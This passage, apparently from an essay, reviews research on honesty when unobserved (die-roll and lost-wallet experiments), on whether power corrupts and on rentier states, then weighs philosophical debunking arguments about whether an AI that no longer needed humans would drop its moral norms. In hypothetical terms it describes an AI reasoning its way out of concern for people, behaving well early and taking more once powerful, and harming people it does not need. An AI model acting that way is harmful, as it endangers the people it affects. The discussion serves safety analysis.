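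Students also cooperated more if they expected their partner to. A student who thought their partner was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate was about 6 points more likely to do so themselves, though some may have decided what to do first and then assumed that others would do the same. Taken at face value, this looks like an internalized norm of returning cooperation, which people follow even when the partner can never reward them. Such a norm protects a partner they expect to cooperate, but it wouldn't do much for someone who had nothing to contribute, which was Barry's complaint about principled reciprocity.

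Some people may also cooperate by mistake. In 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play a game with computers in which players could contribute money to a common fund. People contributed much as they do with human partners, although nobody else could benefit, so at least some players in such games probably misunderstand how to earn the most money.

### Private dice

A lie about a die roll can be much harder to trace than a choice in a game. In an experiment that Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, Swiss students rolled a die in private and reported the result. They received that number of francs, except that a six paid nothing. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could detect lying across the group because honest people would report each number about one time in six.

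Thirty-five per cent of the students reported a five, the most profitable number, and 6.4 per cent reported a six. Nobody had a reason to claim a six falsely, and only a sixth of honest students would roll one, so about six times 6.4 per cent, or 39 per cent, of the students must have been honest. Many of the others lied only a little, claiming a four when they could have claimed a five.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 studies of this kind in 2019, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes made little difference. In the Swiss game, people would average 2.5 francs if everyone were honest and 5 francs if everyone claimed the maximum, so giving up three quarters of the gain would mean averaging about 3.1 francs.

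Kindness can't easily explain these results, because lying takes money only from a research budget. Abeler and his colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The desire to be seen as honest explains the modest lies, because reporting a five looks more suspicious than reporting a four.

Honesty also depends on whether people have to tell the lie themselves. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues reported that about 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When others delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest. The dial let them cheat without stating a false number or asking for one.

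### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment whose subjects didn't know they were being studied. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried out. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also contained the local equivalent of $13.45.

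Employees contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet had no money and 51 per cent when it did. The money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where Cohn and colleagues also tried $94.15, the rate was 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results. Only 18 per cent expected the rate to rise with the amount of money, and the average prediction was a fall from 73 to 55 per cent. Among 279 leading academic economists, 29 per cent expected a rise, and the average prediction was a small fall.

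Security cameras, bystanders and differences between American states' laws on lost property didn't explain the effect. They might have mattered if employees were acting from fear of punishment, since an owner is more likely to complain about losing $94 than a shopping list. Employees also returned the cash with the wallets. When Cohn and colleagues collected a sample, more than 98 per cent of the money was there.

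Their own explanation combines concern for the owner with reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In a simplified version of their model, let *m* be the money, *V* the value to the owner of everything else in the wallet, *e* the effort of writing an email, and *a* the weight an employee gives to the owner's interests compared with her own. Let *t*(*m*) be how bad she would feel about stealing *m*. She returns the wallet if

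*a*(*m* + *V*) + *t*(*m*) > *m* + *e*.

Each extra dollar in the wallet adds a dollar to the finder's temptation to keep it and *a* dollars to her concern for the owner. Few people care about strangers as much as about themselves, so *a* is normally below 1, and concern alone would make her less likely to return a fuller wallet. If *a* is 0.4, she becomes more likely to return a fuller wallet only if her bad feeling about keeping it grows by more than 60 cents for every extra dollar.

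Cohn and colleagues tested the two motives separately. A key is valuable only to its owner, and removing it from the wallet lowered the return rate by 9.2 percentage points, so concern for the owner plays a part. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, with or without a key.

Many employees may instead never have considered taking the money, and may have been deciding only whether the owner's loss justified the bother of an email. A fuller wallet means a larger loss, which would explain the result without any inner struggle. This reading is arguably more favourable to human nature, because it implies that these employees already treated theft as out of the question.

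Unlike Gyges with his ring, however, the employees could be identified, because the assistant knew which of them had accepted the wallet and might have come back. He had also just behaved honestly, and the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped points out that his example may have influenced them. Most of them were at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job.

The comparison between countries is even less reliable. Return rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent, with China among the lowest. In 2023 Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. Few employees had sent an email, as before, but many more had kept the wallet safe for its owner, so the lack of an email isn't good evidence of theft.

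### Why people behave well unobserved

If people behave well only because a researcher is present, we should expect an agent to stop behaving well once it is certain there will be no consequences. The experiments with Hoffman's cardboard box and at the Las Vegas bus stops support this explanation for gifts of money. It can't explain why employees returned the wallets, because they didn't know anyone was studying them, and it doesn't explain well why so many people report a six that nobody else saw.

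People who really care about others should, by contrast, keep behaving well whether or not anyone finds out. The key in the wallet is the best evidence here of such concern. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2011) looked for it in dictator games by varying how much money recipients already had. Somebody who cares only about the recipient's welfare should take this into account, while somebody who enjoys giving has a reason to give anyway. The choices of 40 per cent of dictators fitted pure concern, and those of 66 per cent fitted a mixture of concern and pleasure in giving. But if concern for others were the main motive in these games, List's dictators wouldn't have stopped giving when they were allowed to take, and far more people would have clicked the button.

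Concern for self-image explains those two results better. On this view, people behave well to keep thinking of themselves as decent, and they will accept an excuse if one is available. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found that people still chose ignorance in a double-blind experiment, where they had no need to impress the researcher. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original experiment left it unclear how the excuse works. It might protect people's reputation, make selfishness seem more acceptable by ordinary standards, or spare them guilt, and researchers would have to measure these separately.

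An agent moved by self-image would keep its norms even when no one else could find out, because it would still know what it had done. But it would also be good at finding excuses, like the people in Batson's experiments who ignored the result of their own coin toss. The agent also has to want to be decent, since a tyrant who admired only strength could rob the helpless and think better of himself for it.

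### A habit from repeated life

The remaining explanation is that people bring to the laboratory a habit of cooperating, formed among neighbours and colleagues they will meet again. In 2011 the psychologist Andrew Delton and colleagues proposed an evolutionary version. In their simulation, agents received unreliable clues about whether they would meet a partner again. Over many generations, the agents evolved to cooperate often even when the clues indicated that they would not.

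The reason is that the two possible mistakes don't cost the same. Take the payoffs of the repeated game used earlier, with a patient partner who cooperates until betrayed. Defecting in a one-shot meeting gains 2 points. Defecting in a repeated game with *w* = 0.9 brings in 14 points when cooperation would have earned 30, a loss of 16. If *p* is the chance that the meeting is a one-off, defection pays only when

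2*p* > 16(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.89. A player who is 85 per cent sure of never seeing the partner again should still cooperate.

An agent that does this calculation has no reason to cooperate when *p* is 1. But Delton's agents inherit an evolved tendency to be generous instead of calculating, and such a tendency could persist even in somebody certain of getting away with selfishness. Matthew Zefferman objected in 2014 that the result depends on the simulation allowing so few strategies. With a wider choice, he argued, uncertainty about future meetings doesn't explain one-shot cooperation, and a capacity to learn local norms explains it better.

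David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak suggested in 2012 that people learn the habit of cooperating during their own lives. Cooperation usually benefits them in everyday dealings, so it becomes automatic, and they turn selfish when they have time to notice that an experimental game is different. In their experiments, people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more to a common fund than people who had to wait. If this explanation were right, an intelligent agent with plenty of time to think would be the least trustworthy kind.

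That finding hasn't held up. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments and found a difference of −0.37 percentage points, compared with 8.6 in the original. Counting only participants who kept to the time limits restored a gap of about 10 points. But two thirds of the hurried participants had missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found that the effect of intuition depended entirely on six experiments in which people were told to rely on their emotions.

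These failures count against the idea that reflection makes people selfish. They don't refute the idea that cooperation is a learned habit, which other experiments support better. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand had people play either long repeated games, in which cooperation was profitable, or very short ones, in which it wasn't. Those who had played the long games were then more generous to strangers in one-shot games. Fabbri and colleagues (2024) describe a longer-lasting effect in rural Benin, where randomly chosen villages had received formal property rights. Ten years later, the reform had increased people's respect for strangers' property in a game where they could take it, regardless of enforcement.

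So people can keep following a rule that began with enforcement even where no one enforces it, as Hume thought. These experiments don't show how long the rule would last in someone who never faced enforcement again, because the villagers in Benin still lived under the new property rights and laboratory subjects go back to ordinary life within an hour or two.

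## Whether power weakens moral restraint: evidence since 1972

In a dictator game, one person is safe from another's retaliation for a few minutes. Psychologists have also studied people put in charge of others. In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in another building. Half of the students could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, and the other half could only try to persuade them. Kipnis had invented the workers and scripted their output, so both groups judged the same performance.

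*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) summarizes the results. Students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and used persuasion in only 16 per cent of them. They also thought less of the workers. Students without the powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers tried hard because they wanted to. When Kipnis asked the students whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79 per cent of those without the powers said yes, compared with 35 per cent of those with them.

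There is nothing wrong with offering a pay rise if the job allows it, so the low opinion of the workers is the more worrying result. A boss who thinks people work only because he makes them may feel that he owes them very little. But each group had only 14 students, and the difference over coffee was 11 people against five. Four decades later, MacLellan found no published replication, so he ran a small pilot. His supervisors hardly ever used their powers, and he saw no obvious difference in how the two groups rated their workers. The pilot doesn't support Kipnis, but it was too small to refute him.

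### Feeling powerful

In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory to explain such effects. It holds that powerful people enjoy rewards and freedom, so they concentrate on what they can get, while people without power face threats and punishment, so they watch for danger and hold back. It also predicts that power makes people more likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways. The theory is close to Glaucon's view because it treats much restraint as a response to threats.

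The theory has held up well as an account of boldness. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 432 papers with 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power affected people's pursuit of rewards more than their caution, and it changed their behaviour largely by changing how they felt. But boldness isn't the same as wrongdoing: *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) gives the example of the person at the head of the table, who speaks first and moves decisively.

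The best-known evidence about wrongdoing comes from five experiments on hypocrisy with a total of 338 Dutch students, published in 2010 by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky. In the first, students wrote about a time when they had or lacked power. Some then judged whether people may inflate their travel expenses. Others rolled two ten-sided dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would get. Those who had recalled having power were stricter about expenses but claimed more tickets. In later experiments, students who felt powerful were more lenient towards their own speeding or tax-dodging than towards other people's. But students who recalled power they felt they hadn't deserved judged themselves more harshly than they judged other people.

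These experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Only about 15 students in each group rolled the dice, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Stapel admitted in 2011 that he had invented data in other work. Lammers and colleagues later found that the effect of recalling an episode of power on unethical behaviour depends on how easily people can recall one, and suggested that this is one reason such experiments sometimes fail to replicate.

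In one workplace experiment, according to an LSE blog post, people reported treating their colleagues more abusively on days when researchers had prompted them to feel powerful. They also reported more rudeness from others on those days, so feeling powerful may partly have changed what they noticed.

### Rich drivers and poor drivers

Other researchers have used social class as a stand-in for power, because wealth makes people less dependent on others. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies. In one, a hidden observer at a Californian crosswalk recorded whether 152 drivers stopped for a pedestrian, as the law required. About a third didn't, and drivers of expensive-looking cars failed to stop most often. In a similar study of 274 cars at a junction, such drivers were also more likely to cut in front of others.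 In the laboratory, people who had compared themselves with the very poorest took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, compared with 0.60 among those who had compared themselves with the very richest.

The driving results haven't replicated. Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, repeated both field studies with larger samples and found no sign that high-status drivers behaved worse. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) describes another replication attempt, at a crosswalk in Austria. Of 374 drivers, 19 per cent failed to stop, and the status of the car made no significant difference. It also made no difference at an unmarked crossing, where stopping was only a courtesy.

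Piff and colleagues also asked people to imagine hiring for a job they knew would soon disappear, when the candidate wanted long-term work. Higher-class participants said they would be less likely to tell the candidate the truth. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) included this task in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, a project with 33,536 people. Higher-class people were slightly less likely to deceive the candidate in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. They felt more entitled in three of the four countries, so feeling entitled doesn't necessarily make people lie.

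*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Luan and colleagues, 2025), the largest analysis, points in the same direction. It pooled 471 studies with 2.3 million participants and found that higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous. The correlation was 0.065, so class accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation between people. The correlation was also 0.065 when others could see the behaviour, but only 0.016 when they couldn't. Wu and colleagues say that only a few studies made this comparison, and suggest that higher-class people may care a little more about the reputation they gain from generosity.

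These results refute the claim that the rich are generally less moral. They provide less evidence about power, because a surgeon driving a new Mercedes has no authority over the pedestrian and can still lose her licence.

### Power and character

Some psychologists think that power mostly brings out the dispositions people already have. In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared students who felt responsible for other people's needs with students who expected a return for what they gave. They gave the students a sense of power indirectly, in one experiment by seating them in a professor's chair. MacLellan reports that when the students had to divide work with an absent person, those who expected returns left more of it to that person, while those who felt responsible took on more themselves.

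In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a similar pattern for moral identity. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. They also found that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes research that fits this account, in which power increased feelings of entitlement, especially among people who most wanted power.

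A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gives less reason to rely on good character. In their version of the dictator game, leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could take more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to do this if they had three followers instead of one, or if they had more options to choose from. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power later. The leaders who took the most had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

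If power strengthens good and bad dispositions alike, its average effect across many people could be close to zero. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had made to feel temporarily powerful or powerless. It found that power had no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating.

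The effect of power seemed to depend heavily on whether others could see the behaviour. People who felt powerful helped more when others could see, by three quarters of a standard deviation, and less when nobody could, by 0.37 of a standard deviation, though the margin of error for the second result just includes no effect. This would be the most important result in the field for anyone worried about Gyges' ring, because it suggests that power makes people care more about looking generous and less about being generous.

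The data behind this comparison look unreliable. Only ten of the results concern visible behaviour. Four of these, including the three largest, come from two experiments in an unpublished work and two in a published paper. The two pairs have identical numbers of participants and identical proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same two experiments twice. For five of the 13 results on unseen behaviour, their table lists a negative effect with a margin of error that is mostly or entirely positive, so some of the signs must be wrong. Such mistakes could also affect the overall average. The difference between seen and unseen behaviour is worth testing again, but it can't yet support strong conclusions.

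The large studies show that power makes people bolder, but not that it generally makes them worse. The smaller studies suggest that what people do with this boldness depends partly on their values.

### Rulers who stopped needing their subjects

Oil-rich governments come much closer to not needing the people in their power than any student in a laboratory does. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from outside, such as oil sales, instead of taxing its own people. A government that needs taxes has to keep its people productive, and the same need restrains the self-interested autocrat described by the economist Mancur Olson. It often has to give taxpayers a say as well, because they can hide their money or refuse to pay. According to the rentier-state argument, a government with enough oil can do without their consent.

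In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross analyzed data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for their wealth. This was also true outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments discouraged dissent with low taxes and generous spending, they spent heavily on security forces, and their people were slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that had helped workers organize elsewhere.

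Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries with each other can be misleading, because bad government may cause a country to depend on oil by making its other industries fail. They instead followed individual countries over time, using records from as far back as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country less democratic. In some tests, it seemed to make the country more democratic.

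Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. In their analysis, the damage to democracy appeared only after the takeovers. This is a good reply, since oil can't free rulers from depending on their subjects if the rulers don't receive the money. But it also means the evidence for the argument comes from only a few decades.

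Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its institutions developed when the government needed taxpayers, and they lasted after much of that need was gone, as Hume might have expected. But Norwegian voters can still remove a government that treats them badly, so Norway doesn't show whether a government would restrain itself without any accountability.

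In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to whole populations what oil may have done to the subjects of rentier states. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards. Once AI systems do most of the work, companies and governments will earn little from people's labour, so they will have little reason to invest in people's education or health. Workers will also lose the power to strike. To prevent this, Drago and Laine propose building defences against AI's dangers that don't require giving a few organizations control, spreading AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, and strengthening democracy.

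Automation could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil did. An oil state still needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but machines could replace them. People would then lose their ability to help the government and much of their ability to harm it. But the profits from AI would go first to companies, so governments might come to depend on those companies rather than become independent. Citizens of democracies also have their votes now, before any of this has happened. The comparison with oil is plausible, but its main historical support is weak if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil.

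All of this could be true even if power corrupted no one. For example, a ruler who built schools only because educated people paid more tax could stop building them without becoming more selfish.

### From powerful people to AI systems

Human power is rarely total. Dictators worry about coups, and Kipnis's supervisors knew that a researcher would see what they did. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power and Behaviour*, pooled 245 samples and found that holding power has two opposite effects on caution. It reduces caution by making people feel powerful, but it also increases caution directly, possibly because real positions bring duties and scrutiny. If so, studies of managers and officials understate what people would do with power that brought neither, and we can't use them to predict how an AI with complete power over humans would behave.

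The psychological findings also depend on features of people that an AI may not have. Sabey and colleagues found that power works largely through emotion, and Bendahan and colleagues found that testosterone strengthened its effect. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* attributes the antisocial effects to power over other people rather than control over one's own life. An AI could have complete control over its own affairs without enjoying anyone's obedience. It would then lack some human reasons for cruelty, but that wouldn't give it a reason to be kind, and it might still harm people who were in the way of its goals.

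A language model might reproduce human reactions to power without the hormones or emotions behind them. But the writing it learns from probably makes power look more corrupting than it is. Novels and histories are full of tyrants, and researchers had cited the 2012 paper by Piff and colleagues more than 1,200 times by April 2023. A model in charge of helpless people might behave like a tyrant because that is how such stories usually go, even though most people in that position wouldn't.

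The evidence about character is more likely to apply to AI, if it is right about people. A model that has learned to play a conscientious person might become more careful when it has power, like the people in DeCelles's research. But a model that imitated people closely enough could also behave like Bendahan's honest leaders, who started well and then took more for themselves. Developers would miss this if they checked the model only in the first few rounds.

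The rentier-state argument applies, without depending on imitation, to any agent that treats people well only for what they provide, whether a government, a company or an AI.

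## Whether knowing where morality came from gives a reason to drop it

In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche told a history of morality that he hoped would shake his readers' confidence in it. He claimed that ancient nobles called themselves good, meaning strong and proud, and called common people bad, meaning only that they were low. The people they oppressed resented this but couldn't fight back, so they took revenge by calling the nobles evil and calling those who harmed nobody good. They came to describe their inability to retaliate as kindness and their forced submission as obedience. Nietzsche compared them to lambs, who understandably dislike birds of prey but whose dislike is no reason to blame the birds for carrying off lambs.

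Callicles had also accused the weak of inventing morality to protect themselves. Nietzsche added the complaint that the strong had come to believe in it too. A powerful AI that learned its values from people would likewise have learned them from those weaker than itself, and it would know Nietzsche's criticism.

Even if this history were right, it isn't obvious what would follow, and Nietzsche gave different answers. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, quotes his remark that people lose their belief in God once they understand how it arose. But in *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche warned that even if a morality grew out of an error, that would not settle what it was worth.

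### What a debunking argument can show

Karl Marx had a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing, and some have speculated that it explains what he wrote about alienation. Kahane points out that even if it does, anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims still has to find fault with his reasons. On the other hand, a person who formed a belief by flipping a coin should give it up when she remembers doing so. The origin of a belief counts against it when the cause had no connection with the truth and left no room for good reasons. Kahane gives such arguments a general form:

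1. *Causal premise.* Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process doesn't track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop being confident, but you shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, since it could still be true by luck. (One species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.)

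In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) replaces the pill with evolution. She lists judgments that people make nearly everywhere, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we have a reason to treat people well if they have treated us well. She explains the second by reciprocal altruism, the process that Trivers described. She thinks people inherit pulls toward such behavior rather than complete moral judgments. Chimpanzees and some other animals seem to feel a pull to help those who have helped them. Humans share these pulls and can also put them into words and endorse them.

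Street argues against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Realists could deny that evolution had any connection with moral truth. But then, Street argues, our moral beliefs would be true only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides would reach Bermuda only by luck. Careful reflection couldn't correct them, because people can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which evolution has also shaped.

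Alternatively, realists could say that evolution favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths. Street thinks a simpler and clearer explanation is that a tendency to return favours benefited our ancestors because it made them return favours. It would have benefited them whether or not anyone ought to return favours.

Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should give up morality. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, however they came to have them, once they have tested those values against one another. As Kahane describes his argument, however, Joyce thinks evolution leaves us with no grounds for our moral beliefs one way or the other, though we may have practical reasons to keep morality as a useful fiction. An AI that needed nobody might not have those practical reasons.

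### Singer's attempt to save benevolence

The most hopeful version of debunking for people at the mercy of an AI comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They start with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who could find no rational way to choose between pursuing his own good and promoting everyone's good impartially. They argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why anyone would think a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They attribute that thought to reason. Singer also holds that evolution can explain people's readiness to return favours. If this is right, an AI that debunked its own morality would drop favouritism and the exchange of favours but keep the principle of impartial concern for everyone's good, which protects people however weak they are.

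Kahane doubts that the debunking can stop there. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his back yard. Someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, and that if he counts any he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits people's concern for their relatives, they can't justify it by extending it to everyone.

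Benevolence also needs some idea of what is good for people. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that hardly any belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If evolution discredits this belief, impartial benevolence is left without an idea of what is good for people. If the belief can survive despite its origin, the belief that we owe more to our own children may survive too. Kahane suspects that someone who fully purged their values of evolution's influence would end up with a view that is "more Nietzsche than Singer", perhaps with no place for ordinary well-being.

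Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, adds that complete selfishness can resist debunking at least as well as complete benevolence, because evolution would have favoured neither. It would have favoured people who cared about their relatives and somewhat more about themselves. He also questions de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that the major religious and ethical traditions converge on impartial benevolence, because most of them base duties on roles and reciprocity, though Śāntideva comes close to impartial benevolence. Crisp has still moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion, for a different reason. He can't see how wasting something good for no reason could be rational, and he has come to doubt that a benefit matters more because it is his own.

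### Replies to the debunkers

David Enoch answered Street in 2010 by looking for a third factor that would connect evolved beliefs with moral truths. According to Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, he starts by assuming that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Evolution pushes people towards beliefs that help them survive. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true, even though nobody evolved to perceive moral truth.

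Street objects that such replies beg the question, because the belief that survival is good is one of those under suspicion. Vavova argues that the debunker has a similar problem. The debunker's argument needs the premise that the beliefs evolution favours differ from the true ones. People find this plausible because of cases such as racism. Suspicion of people who looked different may have helped our ancestors, yet racial discrimination is wrong. But the belief that it is wrong is itself a moral belief. If we may not rely on moral beliefs, morality could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs, and we could not tell whether evolution has led people away from it.

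Vavova concludes that debunking arguments generally get weaker as they become more ambitious. Employers who prefer applicants with typically white names over those with typically black names and identical CVs should distrust their own judgment, because they don't think a name or race makes anyone better at a job. A similar argument can't work against all moral beliefs at once, because it would leave nothing to judge them by.

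This is a good reply to anyone who claims that science has shown morality to be mistaken. It is a weaker reply to someone who merely sees no reason to accept morality. Vavova treats that position as a general skeptical challenge, which would apply equally to all beliefs based on sight and hearing.

Other realists question different parts of the argument. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) points out that people may have reached some moral beliefs by recognizing good reasons for them. If so, evolution alone cannot fully explain those beliefs, just as it cannot fully explain mathematical ones. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can answer Street whether or not pleasure is usually good. If it is, evolution has tended to push people towards true beliefs about what is good. If it is not, those beliefs are largely mistaken, and realists can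 accept that skeptical result.

### The argument an AI might use on itself

An AI that knew this literature might reason as follows.

1. I have my norms because humans had them.
2. Humans had them because they needed one another, and would have had them whether or not they were true.
3. I don't need anyone.
4. So I have no reason to keep these norms.

The first two steps form a debunking argument, and the AI's independence adds nothing to it. If arising from need discredits a norm, it discredits that norm for humans too, even though they still need one another. Independence matters only if the AI kept its norms because they were useful, and in that case it could drop them without knowing where they came from. The argument seems stronger than it is because it starts with a doubt about whether the norms are true and then switches to a doubt about whether they are useful.

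The debunking part would also discredit motives the AI might want to keep. A language model that learned kindness from human writing could have learned ambition and self-preservation from it too, and Kahane notes that evolution can explain self-interest as well as altruism. An AI that gave up its concern for people but kept its ambitions would be applying Singer's selective argument in reverse. It might reply that its ambitions came from elsewhere, such as rewards for finishing tasks, but those rewards didn't track moral truth either.

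Moreover, debunking arguments give reasons to doubt beliefs, and caring about something need not rest on a belief. Suppose a woman learns that she got to know her oldest friend only because a teacher seated their class alphabetically. If she had always believed that her friend was the kindest person alive, she might now wonder how she could know that. But she has no reason to stop being fond of her friend, because fondness isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. Likewise, an AI that cared what happened to people could accept Nietzsche's and Street's arguments and still care.

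An AI that cared about people would have a reason to preserve that concern. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it normally has no motive to change it, because it would then probably make fewer paperclips. The same reasoning applies to good goals. An AI that cared about people would expect a future version of itself without that concern to treat them worse, so it would try not to become that version.

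The protection is weaker if the AI looks after people only because it believes morality requires it. If an argument persuades it that morality requires nothing, it loses its reason to do so. Direct concern for people is therefore safer than devotion to doing whatever is right, at least against debunking arguments.

### Norms that lapse by their own terms

A norm can also stop protecting people without anyone questioning it. Suppose an AI has internalized the norm "spare those who can repay you". Once humans can no longer repay the AI, it can harm them without breaking or rejecting the norm.

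The table compares this case with three others.

| How the AI holds its norm | If humans can no longer help or harm it | If it learns why humans had the norm |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the norm because doing so pays | It drops the norm | It has no new reason to change |
| It sincerely holds "spare those who can repay you" | The norm no longer covers humans | It may come to doubt the norm |
| It believes that killing people is wrong, whatever anyone thinks | It has no new reason to change | It may come to doubt the belief |
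| It cares what happens to people | It has no new reason to change | It has no new reason to change |

In Street's example of an evolved norm, the reason to treat someone well is that they *have* treated us well. The people who built an AI and supplied its electricity would always meet that condition, even after they stopped being useful to it. But gratitude might protect people poorly, because the AI could decide that it had done enough in return, or that it owed nothing to people who took no part in building it. Street also lists the judgment that if someone has deliberately harmed us, we have a reason to shun them or seek their punishment, and an AI might count some of its training as harm.

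The norm "don't kill people" makes no exception for people who can't repay you, even if people first adopted it because they feared one another. So we can't tell from the history of human morality how an AI would treat people it didn't need. That depends partly on which human norms the AI learned.

### Whether intelligence would make an AI moral

Some philosophers suggest that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would be moral whatever it had learned. One argument, which Dung takes partly from Peter Railton, is that reasoning well about morality and reasoning well about other things develop together. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers, but it could know what it ought to do without caring about doing it.

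Olle Häggström gave another argument for the same conclusion. If there are knowable moral truths, a superintelligence will know them, and on one view of moral judgment, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung replies that this view concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who hold the view would say only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgment.

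If Dung is right that an agent can know moral truths without caring about people, then an AI's knowledge of those truths is no reassurance that it will care about people. But an agent can presumably also doubt moral truths and still care, which weakens the case for expecting an AI to abandon morality through reasoning.

Dale and Saad worry that debunking arguments could change an AI's values even if the arguments are unsound. Developers would struggle to hide them from a capable system, which could find them online or work them out itself. It might even take a gap in its knowledge as a sign that the arguments were good. It would also know that humans had helped choose its values, and might rebel against them as some people rebel against a religious upbringing. Teaching it to accept only the good arguments is also risky. After learning to reject prejudice against other species because it comes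 from tribal instincts, an AI might go on to reject the importance of friends and family on the same grounds.

For these reasons, Dale and Saad think developers should err towards AIs that change their values too little in response to debunking. A wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, and a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. To test the parliament, researchers could show its members invented evidence that humans evolved to think early death is bad, for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The idea is sensible, but members that had learned from much the same text might all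 be misled by the same argument.

Competition could also remove AIs' concern for people, even if no AI reasoned about morality. In Mohseni's model, this happens when greedy systems outgrow well-behaved ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that when AIs compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour greater intelligence and more options will tend to win, and their values may not suit humans.

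## Would an AI that does not need humans spare them? The arguments since 2008

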